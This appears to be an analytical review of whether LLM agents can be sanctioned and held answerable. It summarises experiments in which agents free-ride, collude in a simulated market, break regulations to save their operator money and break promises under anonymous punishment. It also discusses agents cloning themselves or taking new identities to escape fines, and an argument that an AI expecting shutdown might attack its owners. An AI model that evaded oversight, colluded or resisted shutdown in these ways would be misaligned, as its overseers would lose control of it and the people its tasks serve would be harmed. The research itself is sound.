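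In the small-fine condition, the sentence that introduced the fine also revealed that audits were random and unlikely to catch anyone, so the models may have reacted to the weak enforcement and not to the fine itself. Stating the fine without the odds of an audit would help to separate these explanations. A manager's request to save money also led to many violations, although the regulation and the fine stayed the same.

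The company, not the purchasing assistant, would have owed the fine, and no fine was ever collected. The experiment therefore measures how an agent weighs a possible loss to its operator.

### Games in which agents can punish one another

In a public-goods game, the penalties lower the agents' own scores. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and the players share it equally, whatever each contributed. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

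Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of the public goods game with seven LLM agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and tokens contributed to the pool were multiplied by 1.6. If all seven played together, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In every round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

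| Model | Chose the sanctioning group (%) | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100 | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0 | 5.4 | 0.60 |

On average, models that preferred the sanctioning group contributed more. Because the agents chose their own group, this doesn't show that sanctions keep LLM agents cooperative. A model already disposed to cooperate may join the sanctioning group and contribute even if the sanctions don't influence it. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens while punishing almost nobody. The o3-mini agents were always in the sanctioning group and punished far more often, yet they contributed less.

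One o1-mini agent that joined the group without sanctions wrote that it would contribute nothing because no mechanism there enforced cooperation. If that was its real reason, its choice would fit a response to the threat of punishment. To test whether agents respond to that threat, the experimenters would have to assign them to the two groups at random. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise instead that OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o1-mini, generally cooperated less than the conventional models. The evidence on o1-preview and on o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting is thin, because each had only one run.

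Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave agents no choice of group. He compared groups of four agents that played ten rounds with or without a punishment stage, using six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. An agent could again pay 1 token to take 3 from another. In the human experiments he used as a benchmark, punishment raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. Among the LLM agents, punishment lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

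Contributions may have fallen partly because agents punished generous players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more, which gave them a reason to contribute less. This sometimes began in the first round, when the punishment could not have been retaliation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because contributions fell most at a size where punishment had almost no relation to how much agents gave.

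The agents may not have known that they could be punished. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision explain the pool and list past contributions and earnings, but do not mention the punishment stage. An agent that received only this text could at best have noticed that it earned less than the rules implied. The sanction would then have reduced its earnings without a stated rule or a warning, so its failure to deter is not surprising.

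Teo also changed the name of the sanction while keeping its price the same, calling it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or simply points. No label consistently led to higher contributions, and he concludes that the sanction's economic cost, not its name, reduced cooperation. His numbers do not support this well. At one size, final contributions averaged 5.9 tokens with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment", a larger gap than the fall he attributes to punishment itself. At another, agents with a "fee" contributed slightly more than agents without any sanction. Either the label has an irregular effect, or the averages vary so much by chance that the smaller falls may also be due to chance.

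A central enforcer can avoid some of these problems. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one agent in each group of five the manager. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, with each token spent taking 3 from the target. It had an equal budget for rewards. The other agents' prompts mentioned the manager's powers and gave them the goal of maximising their own earnings, so an agent that avoided punishment was also following its instructions.

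In this game, a player that contributes all 20 tokens loses 13.6 after receiving its share of the pool. The manager can take up to 30 tokens from a single free-rider, enough to make free-riding unprofitable. But if all four workers contribute nothing and the manager divides its punishment equally, each loses only 7.5 tokens, less than it would have lost by contributing. The threat is therefore strong against one or two free-riders but weak against a whole group, unless the manager singles out whoever gives least.

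The most striking result came from groups made up only of Grok 3 agents, where the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything rose from 16 per cent without a manager to 100 per cent with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the change to enforcement. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and in a separate test without a manager, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent, so the manager can confidently be credited with at most a small part of the rise. Qwen Plus contributed in 56 to 76 per cent of decisions under a manager and in 62 per cent with messages alone, so the manager may have made no difference.

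The two tests also had different baseline results. With neither a manager nor messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of decisions in one test and 55.5 per cent in the other. Since results for nominally the same condition differed by about 40 points, five runs per condition are too few to establish even a large difference between conditions.

The mixed-model groups provide a better comparison because agents could exchange messages both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without one, cooperation fell by only half a percentage point in the mixture that excluded Qwen, but by 9 to 19.5 points in the five that included it. In the unmanaged mixtures that contained both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the end of the game. In these groups, a manager seems to help when several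 members are inclined to free-ride. But managers could reward as well as punish, and agents voted on the post every five rounds, so the improvement may not be due to punishment alone.

Another of their experiments comes close to comparing an unexplained penalty with an explained one. In the open version, every agent saw whom the manager had punished, by how much and with what justification. In the anonymous version, the target saw only that it had lost tokens. The experiment measured honesty by how often agents broke promises about their contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when punishment was open, but their rates rose to 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent respectively when it was anonymous. DeepSeek V3 broke no promises in either version, while Qwen broke more than a fifth in both.

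Both versions had the same budget for punishment, so any difference between them probably came from the information. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variance and advise caution about gaps of a few points. The open version made the penalty public, named the punisher and justified the decision all at once, so an agent might keep its promises because it understood the reason for a penalty or because everyone else could see the penalty.

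How readily models punish depends on the options they have. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered both rewards and punishments, every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people in a comparable experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested whether models would punish unfair divisions of 30 units. The models did so more often than people, and their own losses from punishing affected them less. They also punished a split of 16 to 14 about as readily as one of 20 to 10. Such enforcers would give an agent good reason to divide fairly, but they would give an agent that had already decided to take more than its share little reason to take 16 rather than 20.

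### Fines in a simulated market

Punishment in these games depended on other LLM agents, which might punish the wrong player or no one. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead used an ordinary program with fixed rules for enforcement. Their agents ran two competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms could collude without communicating if each concentrated on a different product, since this reduced the competition between them.

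The researchers compared three conditions, running each 90 times. In the ungoverned market, the agents simply pursued profit. In the "constitutional" one, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion. In the "institutional" one, a monitoring program looked for signs of collusion, such as firms specialising or changing their output in step, and a second program imposed the consequences. A first finding led to a warning with no fine. Repeated findings led to fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and in a few cases to suspension from the market. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

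The researchers graded each run from 0 for no sign of collusion to 4 for severe collusion.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 50.0 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4 |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 1.82 | 5.6 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a system of sanctions can change what LLM agents do. With sanctions, the average grade fell in all six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The written ban had no consistent effect. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than in the ungoverned market (2.93).

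Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by incentives, using their own version of the deterrence condition. The firms did suffer losses within the game, since the program issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions. But the institutional condition also changed the prompt by giving both firms a notice in every round that described what the program was monitoring, their current status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

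The notices contained much more guidance than the written ban. A firm told it is under review for specialising, and advised how to recover, may start making both products because it follows advice, regardless of what it stands to lose. The comparison with the ban shows that a general prohibition was not enough, but not that the money mattered. Testing that would require one group that received the notices without paying anything and another that paid without receiving the notices. This would also show whether warnings alone could achieve most of the improvement.

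Another doubt is that the researchers graded the runs by the same two features the monitor looked for, specialisation and the dominance of one firm over a product. A firm could learn to avoid these signs and still keep prices high in another way. Total profits were about 16 per cent lower than in the ungoverned market, which would fit stronger competition, but the researchers note that the fines also contributed to the fall.

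A written rule achieved little here, although Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants nearly always obeyed one. This could be because the tasks differ. The purchasing rule stated which vendors were acceptable, so the assistant could see at once whether a choice complied. A firm in the market had to recognise that its own gradual specialisation amounted to the forbidden conduct, and then give up profit round after round. A notice that identifies the problem may therefore help even a firm that is willing to obey.

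The notices continued throughout each run, so the experiment also does not show how long the effect would last without them. The agents kept written plans and insights from round to round, so a firm could have recorded that specialising leads to fines and acted on that later. Stopping the notices halfway through, while keeping the fines in force, would show whether firms did this.

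## Whether an artificial agent can be the target of a sanction

The two firms in the simulated market kept the same names throughout, and they earned profits that the program could take away. In an open system, an agent may arrive with no money, and after a breach it may leave and come back under another name.

Whether anyone can sanction an artificial agent is two questions: whether a sanction can change what the agent does, and whether the agent can deserve it. The answers can differ, since a program may respond reliably to fines without deserving any of them. A person may also deserve a fine but be too poor for it to change what they do.

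A sanction can change an artificial agent's conduct only if the agent is still the same agent when the penalty arrives, it has something to lose, and the loss affects how it decides what to do.

### An identity that lasts

The delivery agent saves 4 by idling, and the coordinator notices half of its failures, so a fine has to exceed 8 to deter it. Suppose the fine is 10, but any carrier can join the relief operation under a new name for 3. An agent that is fined will then pay 3 for a new name instead of paying the fine. Idling costs it 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, less than the 4 it saves. A fine of 1,000 would work no better than a fine of 10. To deter idling, the coordinator would have to make a new identity cost more than 8.

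The cost of leaving includes the value of what the agent gives up. If the good record under its old name would have brought it 7 in extra work, leaving costs 10 in total, and the average loss of 5 is enough to deter it. But a carrier on its first job has no record to give up.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people, when many auction sites, games and forums let users register under any name they chose. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round some players leave for good, and the same number of newcomers replace them.

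If names are permanent, players can give everyone a reason to cooperate by cheating whoever broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names at will, an offender can return as a newcomer and the others will treat it well. They could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence by anyone, but then one malicious player or one accidental offence would end cooperation for the whole community. Cooperation survives better if established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it. These "dues" make it unattractive to start again under a new name.

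The dues are wasteful because when a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation, while the veteran gains only 1. Average earnings are about 95 per cent of what full cooperation would bring if a tenth of the players leave after each round, and about 86 per cent if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium (a pattern in which no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour) does significantly better.

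An operator can start a software agent for a single task and delete it afterwards, so agents could come and go on an auction site much faster than people. Dues would not restrain an agent this short-lived, because it would be gone before it could benefit from being a veteran.

Programs can also copy themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find it hard to escape a bad reputation because they cannot easily change their bodies or relationships. Software lacks this "identity friction". A sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials for the clone, which could keep everything the agent had learned. Similarly, the owner of an indebted company may close it and open a "phoenix company" in its place.

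When several copies run at once, the coordinator also has to decide whether they are one agent or many. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. The paper is about future systems as capable as people, but the question already affects how the coordinator should set deposits here. A deposit of 10 is enough to deter one delivery agent. If ten copies share that deposit and all of them idle, they save 40 and can lose at most 10, however many failures the coordinator notices. The coordinator would have to demand a deposit for each copy. Threatening to delete one of the ten would also be a weak deterrent, because the other nine would go on pursuing the same goal.

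### Something to lose

An agent that cannot change its name may still be unable to pay a fine. The delivery agent has only 6 to lose, so it risks at most 3 on average by idling, however large the fine. A party that cannot pay in full what it owes for a harm is called "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that this can happen to firms as well as individuals.

Both limits fit into a fuller version of the deterrence condition. Let p be the probability that the agent has to face the penalty and c what it saves by the breach, as before. Let A be the amount that others can take from it, and W what it would lose by walking away, including everything it would leave behind. A fine F then deters the agent only if

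p × min(F, A, W) > c,

where "min" picks out the smallest of the three amounts. Raising the fine helps only as long as F is the smallest. A penniless agent can still lose its access to future work, but that threat is subject to the same limit if the agent can return under a new name.

A sanction may also fail to deter an agent that already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein argue this about artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The owner of such a system has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the owner's. If the system foresees this, the threat of a legal penalty does not deter it, because the penalty cannot leave it worse off than it already expects to be. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such systems the right to hold property, make contracts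 and sue those who injure them. A court could then take a little of a system's property for a small offence and more for a serious one, or bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can be disbarred.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, the prospect of future trade gives each side much of its reason not to attack. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a one-time gain of 5,000, while each contract that both sides honour brings each of them 3. After 1,667 contracts, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that the numbers are only schematic, and that more contracts would be needed if the parties valued later gains less than earlier ones. The result also depends on having no fixed last round. A system that knows its owner will retire it next month has little future trade to lose, whatever rights it has.

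A delivery robot can pose the same problem as the system that expects the worst. If the coordinator scraps every robot that misses a delivery, a robot that has just missed one risks no further penalty by hiding the failure or dumping the rest of its cargo. If lighter breaches brought lighter penalties, it would still have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Elinor Ostrom, who found that institutions were more likely to manage shared resources well if their sanctions varied in severity.

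Small penalties do not require legal ownership. In the public-goods games, agents lost tokens that existed only in the experimenters' records. But somebody has to keep others from emptying the account. If the carrier transfers the robot's earnings to itself every night, a fine the next morning takes nothing from the robot. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have property rights partly because an owner can now take whatever an AI earns.

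Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system that can accumulate wealth can spend it on computing power, political influence or weapons, and so become harder to sanction. They would attach duties to the system's rights, such as a ban on improving its own capabilities without human oversight. Penalties for breaking these duties would depend on how useful the breach was for gaining power, because it might not have done any harm yet. Salib and Goldstein expect that rights would, on balance, reduce the danger, but they concede that an AI would have no incentive to keep the peace if it would lose almost nothing by attacking and had nothing to gain from trade. Their argument that property can help deter an AI therefore applies only when the AI is capable enough to use property but still has reason to fear losing it.

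### A decision that the loss reaches

Even an agent with money and a permanent identity will not change its conduct if a penalty doesn't affect the part that makes its decisions. Planners, learning agents and LLM agents process penalties differently, and many agents combine parts from several suppliers. Leibo and colleagues describe agents whose base model comes from one company, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) from a second and data from a third. They compare assigning blame to "credit assignment" in machine learning, which means working out which part of a system caused an error so that part can be corrected.

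Suppose the delivery robot idles because the firm that fine-tuned its model rewarded it for saving battery power. The coordinator deducts 10 from the robot's account, but the model never reads the balance, so the deduction won't change its next decision. Even if the balance appeared in the model's prompt, the trained preference for saving power could outweigh the deduction. Charging the firm might do more, since it could retrain the model.

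An experimenter can check this condition without settling what goes on inside the agent, by changing only the size or likelihood of the penalty and seeing whether the agent's conduct changes. Okamoto and colleagues came close to such a test with their purchasing assistants. The wording of the rule evidently affected Gemini 3 Flash more than the size of the fine did, so a regulator could not rely on heavier fines alone to steer an agent like that.

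### Registers and forfeitable funds

The people who run a system can try to create the first two conditions, because these depend partly on institutions. Leibo and colleagues propose that registrars issue certificates to agents, and that an agent without one may not do business. The certificate gives others a fixed address for complaints, and an authority can revoke it, so the agent has something to lose. They outline two designs.

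| | Individualist design | Relational design |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the agent | A permanent identifier | Its roles: whom it works for, with and under |
| What the registrar checks | The operator's identity, the code and perhaps a financial stake | Who created the agent, who will supervise it and which organisation it belongs to |
| Who bears the consequences of harm | The offending agent, and its operator if anyone can find one | Mainly the offender, but also its supervisors, peers and organisation |
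| What a new agent starts with | Possibly a clean record, or a period of probation | The reputation of its creator |

Under the individualist design, the coordinator would revoke the delivery robot's certificate and leave similar robots alone. This avoids penalising agents that did nothing wrong, but the registrar has to recognise the offender when it reapplies. To count as new in the technical sense, an agent must start from default settings, carry over no stored information and have its own cryptographic keys. A robot that secretly kept its memories would not qualify, but the registrar would have to find the memories to know that.

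The relational design makes a fresh start harder because a newcomer needs others to vouch for it, and those who vouch risk a penalty if the newcomer causes harm. A robot whose teammate misses a delivery might face probation along with the rest of its team. Because the robot faces this penalty whether it worked or idled that day, the penalty doesn't strengthen its own reason to work, but it does give the robot a reason to watch the others. However, a careful robot may refuse to join a team it cannot supervise, and teammates who share a penalty have a motive to conceal one another's failures.

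Either kind of register has to limit how many identities one party can obtain. Friedman and Resnick designed an identifier that each person can receive only once in a given community, without revealing who they are. In their illustration, a player writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The player can then show the sheet to prove that the name is genuine, although the intermediary has never seen the name. Encryption can do the same electronically.

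The scheme requires that each player start with one true identity, which a program lacks. A registrar could count operators instead, and Leibo and colleagues suggest tying agents to human operators where they exist. But the problem remains for operators who can set up a new company or borrow another person's identity as easily as an agent can change its name.

Registration also achieves little if unregistered agents can work anyway. Leibo and colleagues want the few companies that supply large language models to act as gatekeepers, checking an agent's credentials and record of sanctions before serving it. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with one that had lost its certificate, or risk a sanction themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare this to outlawry, by which medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from an offender. The gatekeepers would have no control over an operator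 that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. But its agent would still need customers, so it could lose business if others generally refused to deal with it.

Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law to address an agent's lack of assets. An owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. They suggest a "digital peculium", under which an agent would need insurance, or registered capital in something like an escrow account, to cover damage it might cause.

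The right size for the fund depends on its purpose. A fund of 10 is enough to deter the delivery agent. But if the district loses 100 when the supplies do not arrive, the fund leaves 90 unpaid, and a Roman-style cap would protect the carrier from paying the rest. One fine also empties the fund, so the coordinator has to suspend the agent until somebody refills it. If the carrier refills it automatically and the agent's program does not respond, the fund partly compensates the district without deterring the agent.

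Requiring money in advance keeps some agents out. Friedman and Resnick show this for a nonrefundable entry fee that everyone pays. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average and can earn about 1 per round, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating once gains a player 1. The fee would have to exceed 100 to stop rich players from cheating and registering again, but a poor player who expects to earn 10 will not pay that much. A deposit burdens well-behaved agents less because they get it back, but an authority has to decide who forfeits it. A charity with a single donated robot may still be unable to afford the deposit.

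Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds the same tension for people and firms. Minimum asset requirements may improve their decisions about risky activities, but may also undesirably exclude parties with few assets. Insurance lets such parties take part. It tends to strengthen their incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and to weaken it otherwise. An insurer that could read the robot's trace could charge more after skipped battery checks. Without access to the trace, it would have to charge the same for careful and careless robots, so checking the battery would not lower the carrier's premium.

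### Whether a machine can deserve punishment

None of this makes it appropriate to blame the robot. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be held responsible for a war crime that involves a decision by an autonomous weapon, and finds no one suitable. Blaming the programmers is fair if they were negligent. But they may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control its choices. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by deploying the weapon, as officers do with artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer is then held responsible for decisions that someone or something else made.

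Sparrow holds that a machine, like any other party, can be morally responsible only if others could punish it. One could dock a robot's wages if it earned any, restrict its movements, damage it or destroy it, but he thinks these count as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that people find morally compelling. His test is whether, on learning that a punished robot had been innocent, we would believe that we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would no longer avoid the loss of a soldier. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever pass, though he does not claim to have proved it.

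The delivery robot clearly fails this test. If the coordinator fined it by mistake, there would be good reasons to refund the fine, because the carrier would have lost money and a learning robot would draw the wrong lesson. But few people would say that the robot itself had a grievance.

When a machine does serious harm, people who want somebody punished may find no suitable target. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch the "retribution gap". Leibo and colleagues mention one way to fill it, citing an argument that sanctions on an AI can satisfy a human psychological need for justice. Sparrow anticipates this argument and replies that an act does not become punishment because it satisfies a desire for revenge. There is also a practical worry that a grieving family, after watching the authorities scrap a robot, may be less likely to ask why the operator sent it out.

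But sanctions have other purposes, which do not require the target to deserve punishment. Kun sees reward and punishment only as tools for steering future behaviour. Leibo and colleagues list deterrence, removing a faulty agent from operation, and reform, in which the agent learns from its mistake. A large enough fine will lead a cost-minimising robot to work, and excluding a robot that keeps crashing into people protects them, whether or not the robot can suffer.

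A sanction is least obviously necessary when its purpose is reform. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a mechanism for correcting errors, since criticism leads people to revise how they understood a situation in which they chose wrongly. It argues that socially useful robots will need a machine version of guilt. But if the delivery robot misjudged a road, a message telling it so may correct it as well as a fine would. A loss adds something only when the robot understood the norm and had a reason to break it, such as the 4 it saves by idling.

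Giving up on desert also removes a familiar limit on punishment, that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. Sanctions on machines that cannot suffer need other limits. Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties could make it impossible for AIs to cooperate productively. In a relief operation, a carrier that faces ruin over one late delivery may withdraw its robots. Limits also matter because people usually bear some of the loss from a sanction.

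### Sanctioning the operator instead

It would be simpler to require every agent to have a responsible person or company and to direct all sanctions at them. A carrier company usually has a registered name, money and managers who notice losses, so it tends to meet all three conditions better than its robot does. It can also have the robot reprogrammed. Sparrow's doubts about the commanding officer do not rule out this arrangement, because they concern blame and punishment. A carrier can owe compensation for a risk it chose to run even if it did nothing blameworthy.

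According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems now have neither legal rights nor legal duties, however capable they are. They are property, like other software, and their owners may copy, alter or delete them at will. A coordinator can still suspend a robot's access or reduce its balance in the operation's own records, since neither step depends on the robot's legal status. But a court can order only a person or an organisation to pay. The certificates and the digital peculium that Leibo and colleagues describe are proposals for changing this.

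They expect a rule that every agent must have an owner or guardian to fail in several cases. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers may keep running after its owner dies. An owner may hide behind shell companies or a decentralised network. An agent built from open-source code may have contributors around the world, none of whom is clearly responsible for it. Even an identifiable owner may escape liability by arguing that it neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. Some of these agents could be useful, such as one that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, but the agent or the world around it might change with nobody in charge.

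Some of these cases count against the simpler rule more than others. Legislators could deal with owners who plead ignorance by making them liable whether or not they foresaw the harm, and with dead owners by letting a certificate lapse unless a living person or an existing company renews it. If gatekeepers can keep out agents without a certificate, they can also keep out agents without an operator. But if an agent operates outside any register and nobody admits to owning it, the authorities have no one to sanction except the agent.

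Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent a limited legal personality, modeled on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and, if its owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, sell it to pay for the harm it caused. This law developed because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hard to sue, and it did not require anyone to believe that ships are conscious. In the same way, a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. On this view, personality consists of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote or any claim to welfare.

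Making an agent liable might let its operator escape liability. Suppose a carrier gives its riskiest deliveries to a robot that is a legal person with a fund of 10. If the robot causes harm of 100, the carrier loses at most the 10 it put in, and the victims bear the other 90. The carrier can then fund another robot. It would have less incentive to choose safe software than if it were liable for the full 100. This objection is weaker for agents with no identifiable owner, which Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind, but a carrier could try to make its ownership hard to trace to get the same protection. Lawmakers would have to keep operators liable alongside their agents, and reserve the agent's separate liability for cases in which a serious search has found no operator.

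Arresting a ship may compensate the victims and bring a reluctant owner to court, but the threat of arrest cannot deter the ship itself. An ownerless program in the same legal position could be deterred, as a sailor can, if it took more care in order to protect its funds. If it did not, seizing the funds would still pay some of the victims and perhaps stop the program from running, which may be all that a court needs.

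## How an agent is required to give reasons

An agent has to supply reasons itself, whereas a court can seize a program's funds without asking it anything. Before anyone can demand reasons, the group has to settle who may ask for them, which questions the agent must answer, and what counts as an answer.

### Standing to ask

Chopra and Singh use the legal term "standing" for one party's right to call on another to explain its conduct. In their model, standing comes from an expectation that the group treats as legitimate. For example, people who share a meeting room may usually switch off the lights when they are the last to leave. That habit alone gives nobody grounds to complain if the lights are left on, but once the group declares it a rule, the last person out can be called on to explain.

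The result is an "accountability requirement", which specifies an account-giver, an account-taker, a condition, and what the account-taker may expect once the condition holds. In the relief operation, the condition might be that a carrier has accepted a job, and the coordinator may then expect it to deliver by noon or send word that it cannot. If it does neither, the coordinator has standing to ask why, but a passer-by who notices a robot parked at the roadside does not.

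The party in charge can also owe an account of its conduct. A party that grants a permission is answerable for making it usable, just as one that makes a promise is answerable for keeping it. If the coordinator permits robots to request mapping flights and then ignores their requests, the robots have standing to complain about the coordinator.

An account-giver is free to break an accountability requirement and answer for the breach. A physician may miss a routine appointment because of an emergency, and Chopra and Singh suggest that a patient who learns the reason may trust the physician more than before. The delivery robot is in a similar position if it gives way to a rescue robot and misses its deadline. Software that made the robot always keep to its schedule would prevent the breach, but it would also prevent the robot from making the better decision to give way.

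Chopra and Singh argue in *The Thing Itself Speaks* that a fixed penalty can weaken the duty to explain. They are objecting to Feigenbaum and colleagues, who define accountability as punishment. Suppose a nurse loses his bonus for giving a controlled drug without a prescription. If the rule amounts to "get a prescription or lose the bonus", a nurse who gives up the bonus has complied and owes nobody an explanation. The hospital would still want one, because the nurse might deserve a reward if the patient was dying. The argument works only against a penalty that replaces the duty to explain, since a hospital can both withhold the bonus and demand an explanation.

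Chopra and Singh also hold that only people and organisations can be account-givers. They see little sense in calling scheduling software accountable for scheduling a meeting, although an agent may do much of the work for the person who is accountable. Cranefield and colleagues instead make the software agent the account-giver. The choice affects who faces the consequences of a bad answer. Even if the carrier owes the account and its robot only supplies it, both sides still need to know what a satisfactory answer would contain.

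### The duty to answer

Cranefield and colleagues define answerability as a conditional obligation. In simplified notation, an agent is answerable if the following holds for every question q:

Asked(q) and q ∈ QL ∩ S ⇒ O[ag → at: Answer(q, δt), within rt]

Asked(q) means that the account-taker has just asked question q, Answer(q, δt) is a valid reply based on the trace of the period δt, and O marks an obligation. The formula means that if the account-taker has just asked an in-scope question, the account-giver must send a valid reply before the time limit. The examples in the table are invented settings for the relief operation.

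| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ag | The account-giver | The delivery robot |
| at | The account-taker | The coordinator |
| QL | The language in which the account-taker must phrase its questions | A format for questions about actions, plans and beliefs |
| S | The scope, or the matters the questions may concern | Relief deliveries, but not the robot's work for other clients |
| δt | How far back the questions may reach | Two days |
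| rt | The time allowed for a reply | Ten minutes |

The parties can agree on the language and scope, or somebody can impose them. Each setting limits what the coordinator can find out. With these values, a question on Friday about a decision on Monday would go too far back, and the robot would not have to keep records for that long. Because of the time limit, a robot that has not replied after ten minutes has broken a norm, and the coordinator may sanction it for that alone, whether or not it did anything wrong on the road.

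The definition lets the two parties decide what counts as a "valid reply", but Cranefield and colleagues propose one version. They treat the trace of the agent's reasoning as a set of facts and a question as a statement that may contain blanks. For example, "The robot took road X", where X is the blank, is a question about which road the robot took. Let T be the facts in the trace that fall within the permitted period and are relevant to the question. If relevance can't be defined precisely, a possibility they leave open, T is the whole trace for that period.

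If there is no way to fill the blanks so that the statement follows from T, the agent may validly reply that it has no answer. If there is a way, a valid reply consists of a filling σ and a set of reasons R taken from T, which must meet two conditions:

- T ⊨ σ(q): the completed statement follows from the trace.
- T \ R ⊭ σ(q): the completed statement no longer follows once somebody removes the reasons from the trace.

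T stands for the reasoning the agent actually went through, including the options it rejected and the actions that failed, not just what it wrote down. An agent that kept poor records therefore cannot use "no answer" as an excuse.

### Which facts count as reasons

In Cranefield and Oren's scenario, the unmapped obstacle delayed the delivery robot by several hours, during which the condition of the wounded became much worse. The coordinator asks why the robot did not request a special mapping flight.

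One way to put this question in the form the definition needs is as the statement "my norms did not let me request a flight". The statement has no blanks, and the reasons attached to it answer the "why". Suppose T consists of five facts:

- The norm: a robot may request a flight only if its mission has a priority above 5 and its latest map is at least a day old.
- The mission had a priority above 5.
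- The latest map was two hours old.
- A rescue robot was blocking the direct road.
- An obstacle was blocking the detour.

Without the map's age, the other four facts don't settle whether the robot could have requested a flight, so the map's age counts as a reason. The norm is also a reason, because without it nothing in the trace forbids a request. Removing the mission's priority makes no difference, since the map was too recent anyway. The two blocked roads explain why a flight would have been useful, but not why the robot didn't request one.

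In the scenario, the robot gives a valid reply by mentioning both the norm and the map's age. Mentioning the map's age alone would also be valid, because removing it is enough to break the inference. Mentioning all five facts would be valid too, because nothing follows from an empty trace. The definition rules out a reply that mentions only the blocked roads, but it allows one that is incomplete or that obscures the reasons with irrelevant detail.

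A designer could also require that the reasons be enough on their own to establish the answer and that they include nothing superfluous. Cranefield and colleagues impose neither condition because they think the right reasons depend on the subject and the situation. For example, a coordinator who wrote the norm only needs to hear how old the map was. The researchers expect the parties to fill any gaps through further questions.

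The definition requires more when an action had two sufficient reasons. Suppose another norm forbids requesting flights in high winds, and the wind was high that day. If the robot cites only the map norm and the map's age, its reply is invalid, because the wind and the wind norm still rule out a request. The reply has to include at least one fact from each reason. This helps the coordinator, who might otherwise relax the map norm and then find that the robot still requests no flights on windy days.

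However, the robot can avoid this requirement if the coordinator instead asks it to fill in X in the statement "Condition X ruled out a flight". The robot may answer "the age of the map" and leave out the wind, because its reasons need to support only the completed statement. One correct answer is enough for a valid reply, so a coordinator who wants every ground has to ask for all of them.

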